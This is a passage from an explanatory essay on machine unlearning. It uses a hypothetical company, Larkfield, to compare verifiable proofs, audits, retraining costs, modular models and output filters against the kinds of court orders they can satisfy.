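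The argument by Thudi and colleagues also allows for tests that prove unlearning failed. If an expert gets the supposedly unlearned model to produce a chapter of the novel that the prompt did not supply, Larkfield's claim fails regardless of its records. A court can therefore reject a claim of unlearning based on the weights alone, but it needs other evidence to accept one.

Since then, researchers have tried to make the procedure itself verifiable. In *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* (2022), the company produces a cryptographic proof that it trained the model on a particular dataset. After a deletion request, it proves that it ran the unlearning procedure correctly and that the deleted item is not in the new dataset. *zkUnlearner* (2025) uses zero-knowledge proofs, which let an outsider check a calculation without seeing the private data, and adds defences against two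 known ways of forging.

Such a proof does not show that the procedure works. Larkfield could prove that it had run gradient ascent correctly, and the model might still reproduce the novel after compression. Proving that one file was absent would not rule out a second copy of the book under another name. Thudi and colleagues expected that auditors would also need controls on where training data comes from.

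When certified unlearning has a small ε, an outsider who tests the model can hardly tell it from one retrained without the data, so an auditor must check the proof and the code instead.

*Governing AI Forgetting* (2026) models an auditor who inspects a company several times and penalises it if it fails even once. If each inspection independently had a 10% chance of detecting a violation, 20 inspections would detect it about 88% of the time. But if each had a 1% chance of wrongly flagging an honest company, the same policy would penalise about 18% of honest companies. A regulator would do better to investigate further after a failed inspection than to penalise the company immediately.

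The evidence a court should ask for depends on the claim. If the novelist argues that the weights contain her book, an expert should test them directly, in both their original form and the compressed form Larkfield serves, and again after major updates. If an order covers any model developed with the user's photographs, as the FTC's order against Everalbum did, the data Larkfield used and the older weights it started from matter more. The expert would then need the list of training files, the code and the training logs, and should rerun part of the training.

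In both cases the expert would want the old weights for comparison. A court that orders Larkfield to delete those weights should therefore set the deadline after the audit, and could have an independent custodian hold them until then.

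## What retraining delivers and which orders each method can satisfy

If Larkfield trains a new model from random weights on data that excludes its copy of the novel, nothing in the new weights can come from that copy. The novelist's expert then has to check what went into the training, but does not have to search the weights for traces of the copy. This is why researchers measure unlearning against a retrained model.

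Larkfield would have to give up everything the old model had learned. If it started from the old weights, or used the old model to write or select the new training text, some of the novel's influence could carry over to the new model. Even training from scratch removes only the data that Larkfield identifies and leaves out.

### What the new training data may still contain

Deciding what to leave out of the retraining data is difficult, as Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) explain in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*. Larkfield can delete the pirated file, but other websites may carry a second copy, long quotations or a summary of every chapter. If a user asks Larkfield to remove photographs of him, it must decide whether to also remove family photographs, or pictures in which he is only in the background.

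The paper gives the example of CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on images with Creative Commons licences. It can still draw a recognisable Mickey Mouse, because people had shared their own photographs of Disney characters under those licences.

In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) tested whether the same thing happens with text. They trained models with about 350 million to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages. They gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document and checked whether it continued with exactly the next 25. The 1.6-billion-parameter model did so for 151,598 passages. The researchers then deleted the passages each model had completed and trained new models from scratch.

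Deleting only exact 50-token matches left the new models able to complete up to 40% of the deleted passages. Deleting every 50-token stretch that shared even five consecutive tokens with one of the passages reduced the share to about 1%, but it also removed 31% of the training text.

Liu and colleagues looked up a random sample of the passages that the new models could still complete, and the training data still contained a near-duplicate of each one. Many of the passages were web templates, such as a genealogy site's standard paragraph with a different surname in it. Under the strictest deletion rule, more of them were predictable patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), which repeated the exact-match experiment on another model, also found that many of the memorised passages were licences and other standard text.

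Twenty-five tokens is usually fewer than 20 words, and websites repeat their templates far more often than they repeat a typical novel. The experiment therefore gives little reason to expect a retrained model to recite a chapter of an obscure book. But it shows that Larkfield would need to search for more than exact copies.

A dishonest developer could also exploit this weakness. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned models on up to 2,000 altered versions of a text the models had not seen. In one test, they replaced about half the tokens with random ones, and even a 500-million-parameter model completed the original word for word. Larkfield could put the novel back this way, and an auditor who searched its data for long passages from the book would find none.

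If a retrained model also produces a passage from the novel, Larkfield's copy of the book may still have caused the original output. Larkfield might argue otherwise, but Bogen and colleagues call this reasoning incorrect because the new training data may contain other copies or adaptations of the book. If the retrained model does not produce the passage, that is only weak evidence that Larkfield's copy was the cause, because even two models trained on identical data can give different outputs.

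### Copies and descendants of the old model

Retraining creates a new model but leaves the old one unchanged. Suppose that in 2024 Larkfield distilled its model into a smaller one for phones and let a hospital fine-tune a copy of the weights. Both derived models would keep working as before. To extend the removal to them, Larkfield would have to distil the new model, and the hospital would have to repeat its fine-tuning on the new weights. These steps would take much less computation than the main training, but the second would require the hospital's cooperation.

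The hospital's model probably still contains any passages the original memorised, because fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly. The phone model is less likely to contain them because it started from new weights, but it would still have much of the general ability the original gained from the books. A copyright claim over stored text would therefore be stronger against the hospital's model. An order to give up every benefit should cover both models.

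The old model can also influence a new one through the web. If customers have posted its answers online, Larkfield may collect them as training data for the replacement. Larkfield could filter out the answers it recognises, but it is unlikely to find them all.

If Larkfield had released its weights, it could not retrieve the copies people had downloaded. It could not rely on an output filter either. Bogen and colleagues point out that a file of weights cannot enforce a filter, so everyone who builds a service on the weights would have to add one. A court could still order Larkfield to stop distributing the weights and to notify known users.

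Developers therefore need to remove doubtful material before they release a model. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes moving hazardous knowledge into removable parts of a model and cutting those parts out of the public version. The researchers then applied a light round of representation misdirection. They report results comparable with the best methods that edit weights directly, but matching those methods is a weaker standard than matching a retrained model.

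### What retraining costs

The usual estimate of the computation needed to train a language model is:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

For every token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how the weights should change. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs:

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

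A graphics processor (GPU) that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would need about 4.4 million hours. Ten thousand of them would finish in about 18 days.

That speed may be slightly optimistic. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) reports training a 7-billion-parameter model on one trillion tokens, using 512 Nvidia H100 GPUs for three days. By the same formula, each GPU performed about 3.2 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. The larger model would need about 5.5 million GPU-hours at this lower speed.

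Each dollar in the hourly price of a GPU therefore adds between $4.4 million and $5.5 million to the cost of the run. At an illustrative price of $3 an hour, the run would cost about $13 million to $17 million. This leaves out trial runs, failed runs, staff, data licences and the later training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. It also leaves out the income Larkfield would lose if it had to close the service in the meantime.

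The extra cost of retraining may be much smaller for a company that was already going to replace its model. Few companies would rebuild a 2021 model exactly as it was. If Larkfield already plans a successor, leaving out the books and photographs adds little computation, although the new model may be worse at fiction and faces. Otherwise, Larkfield would do better to handle many requests in one retraining run.

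### Records and modular models

Good training records let a developer repeat only part of the training. In *Unlearning at Scale*, Abdullah X (2025) logged which examples each training step used, the random seeds and other settings, and saved copies of the weights. To remove an example, the software returns to a copy saved before that example first appeared and repeats the later steps with a blank in its place. On a model with about 2.8 billion parameters, the result matched, bit for bit, a separate run without the deleted data.

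This saves little when the deleted data is scattered. If k pieces appear at random points in the training, the first appears on average 1/(k + 1) of the way through. The developer has to repeat about half the training for one piece, but more than 98% for a novel cut into 64 pieces. Larkfield could not use the method unless it had kept the log and suitable copies of the weights in 2021.

FlexOlmo goes further by giving each data source its own removable part of the model. Shi and colleagues first trained a model on public data. They then kept it fixed while training a separate expert, a sub-network within the larger model, on each of seven other collections, including news, creative writing and Reddit posts. In the combined model, a router sends each token to four of the eight experts, counting the public one. A developer can withdraw a collection by deleting its expert. When the researchers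 deleted the news expert, the model became worse at writing news but changed little on unrelated tasks.

Keeping the data separate can reduce performance. A version with four experts averaged 47.8 on a set of tests, while a conventional model trained on all the same data together, with about twice the computation, scored 51.5. With equal computation, the conventional model was trained on half as much data and scored 46.3.

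Deleting an expert removes all influence of its data only if the rest of the model never learned from that data. *What If This Source Had Never Been Used?* (Murata, Takida et al., 2026), a paper on image generators, sets out conditions for this. Each part must learn from its own source alone, and the rule for combining the parts must not depend on anything learned from the deleted source. FlexOlmo has an optional step that tunes the router on public documents resembling each collection. Using that step could leave a faint trace of a collection in the router after its expert is deleted.

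A developer cannot give each of millions of documents its own expert. In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) instead give each document its own combination of neurons. They trained a one-billion-parameter model on about six million Wikipedia articles. In each layer, all the articles share 500 neurons, and each article also has its own combination of 100 from a pool of 8,000. Facts that appear in only one article tend to be stored in that article's combination.

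When Ghosal and colleagues switched off an article's combination of neurons, the model lost the facts found only in that article about as thoroughly as a model retrained without it. It kept facts that other articles also contained. They also trained a model on the *Harry Potter* books and switched off the books' neurons. When they trained it again on part of the text, it relearned the books at about the same rate as a model that had never seen them. By contrast, fewer than ten steps of training undid negative preference optimisation. Switching off neurons came close to retraining but did not match it exactly, and the researchers did not test larger models.

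Switching neurons off stops the model from using them but leaves their weights in the file, which may not satisfy a court that has ordered the removal of a stored copy. The developer can set those weights to zero, but each neuron in the pool is shared by about 75,000 articles. Zeroing the neurons for 80 random articles would erase about 63% of the pool and probably damage the model's knowledge of many other articles. Zeroing therefore seems better suited to permanently removing a few large sources, such as Larkfield's pirated collection.

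Like SISA, all three approaches require planning before training, so Larkfield could use them only in its next model.

### Removing data and controlling outputs

Like Ren and colleagues, Bogen and colleagues distinguish between removing data from the weights and suppressing it in the outputs, and they warn that neither guarantees the other. For example, a model that never saw a person's medical records might infer the person's illness by combining patterns from similar people with details in the prompt.

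The paper argues that judges and regulators should specify which of the two they want and expect reasonable efforts rather than perfect results. Several of its authors worked for Google or Microsoft, which would benefit from a lenient standard. But the distinction is sound, and the experiment by Liu and colleagues, some of whom also worked on this paper, supports it. Bogen and colleagues also predicted that technical solutions were unlikely to improve much soon. Modular models have since made removal more practical, but they do not guarantee what a model will output.

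In *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning*, Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay (2026) argue that researchers should stop using the retrained model as their standard. They would rather have a model that trained on a person's data, with a certified limit on how often it reveals that data, than one that never used the data but might reveal the same facts anyway. They also argue that a model's closeness to a retrained model is a poor guide to its behaviour, because a small change in the weights can greatly change the outputs.

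Their criticism applies to methods that only measure the distance between two sets of weights, but not to certified removal, where a small ε also limits how much the probability of any output can differ from a retrained model's. They are right, however, that the retrained model may itself produce unwanted outputs.

The basic form of a certified limit on outputs assumes that future prompts will resemble those used in testing, and a customer deliberately trying to extract the novel breaks that assumption. Even a valid limit would not show that Larkfield had stopped storing the novel.

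Abdullah X reports that Yoon and colleagues (2026) would use the word "unlearning" only for removing specified training data, and would give suppression and refusals other names. This would help courts, because a company that claimed to have unlearned a book would be making a claim about its training data that an auditor could check.

### Matching orders to methods

The table assumes that a company which retrains its model or uses exact unlearning also destroys the old weights and the unlawful source files. Deletion means destroying the model, its copies and those files, whether or not the company replaces the model.

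| Order | Output filter | Approximate unlearning | Exact unlearning | Retraining | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop certain outputs | Mostly, on a hosted service | Partly | Not by itself | Not by itself | Yes |
| Remove a stored copy | No | Not proved | Yes, if the company finds every copy | Yes, if the company finds every copy | Yes |
| Erase one person's data | No | Not proved | Yes, if the company finds all of it | Yes, if the company finds all of it | Yes |
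| Give up all benefit | No | No | Future benefit only | Future benefit only | Future benefit only |
| Stop using the model | No | No | Only if the order allows a changed model | Yes, once the old model is offline | Yes |

If the novelist only wants Larkfield to stop reproducing long passages, a filter is the cheapest remedy and the best one to try first. It will miss some paraphrases, so the order should specify how similar an output may be to the book. Approximate unlearning can make the passages rarer, but they may return when Larkfield compresses or updates the model. Retraining and exact unlearning remove Larkfield's copy of the book but not quotations in other sources, so Larkfield should add a filter even after retraining. Deleting the model stops all its outputs, but it is excessive if a filter would be enough.

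An order to remove the stored novel requires a change to the weights, so a filter cannot satisfy it. Approximate unlearning might, but researchers have recovered supposedly removed information too often for a court to assume that it works. Exact unlearning would be enough, but Larkfield did not build its model to support it, so the company would have to retrain or delete the model. Before retraining, it should search its training data for other copies of the novel and near-duplicates of its passages. The court should also specify whether the order covers a few lines quoted in a lawful review.

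A filter does not erase the user's photographs from the weights either. Courts have sometimes accepted suppression in privacy cases, as in a 2019 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice on requests to remove Google search results. But that case was about what people in the EU could find, whereas Larkfield's user also objects to what the company keeps. Ren and colleagues note that data protection law may require strong guarantees of removal. Approximate unlearning could be enough if the resulting model passed the EDPB's anonymity test, but Larkfield would have to prove that it did.

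Retraining gives the user more certainty but takes longer. Newatia and colleagues report that organisations often collect deletion requests and process them in batches, which can leave people's data in place for months. California gives a business 45 days to respond to a request, extendable to 90. In Europe, an authority could restrict the use of Larkfield's model while the user waits. Since none of the users consented to the training, Larkfield should leave out all the photographs it took from the app. This is also easier than looking for one person's face. Larkfield would still have to search its other data for pictures of the user who asked for erasure.

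No technical method can make Larkfield give up all its benefit. A filter leaves the model's abilities intact, and approximate unlearning may leave most of what the books and photographs contributed. Retraining, exact unlearning and deletion can stop Larkfield from using that contribution, but Larkfield would keep four years of revenue, the customers it gained and whatever its engineers learned from building the first model. A court that wants to take those away also has to order a payment.

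An order to stop using the model is the easiest to check, at least for a hosted service. Larkfield could comply by switching the model off, while deleting it would also prevent the company from bringing it back. Filters and approximate unlearning do not satisfy the order, because they leave a modified version of the same model in service. Larkfield can replace the model with a retrained one, and a court could allow the hospital a short transition. The order should also name the hospital's copy and the phone model. Otherwise, Larkfield could shut down its main service and keep selling a model distilled from the same weights.
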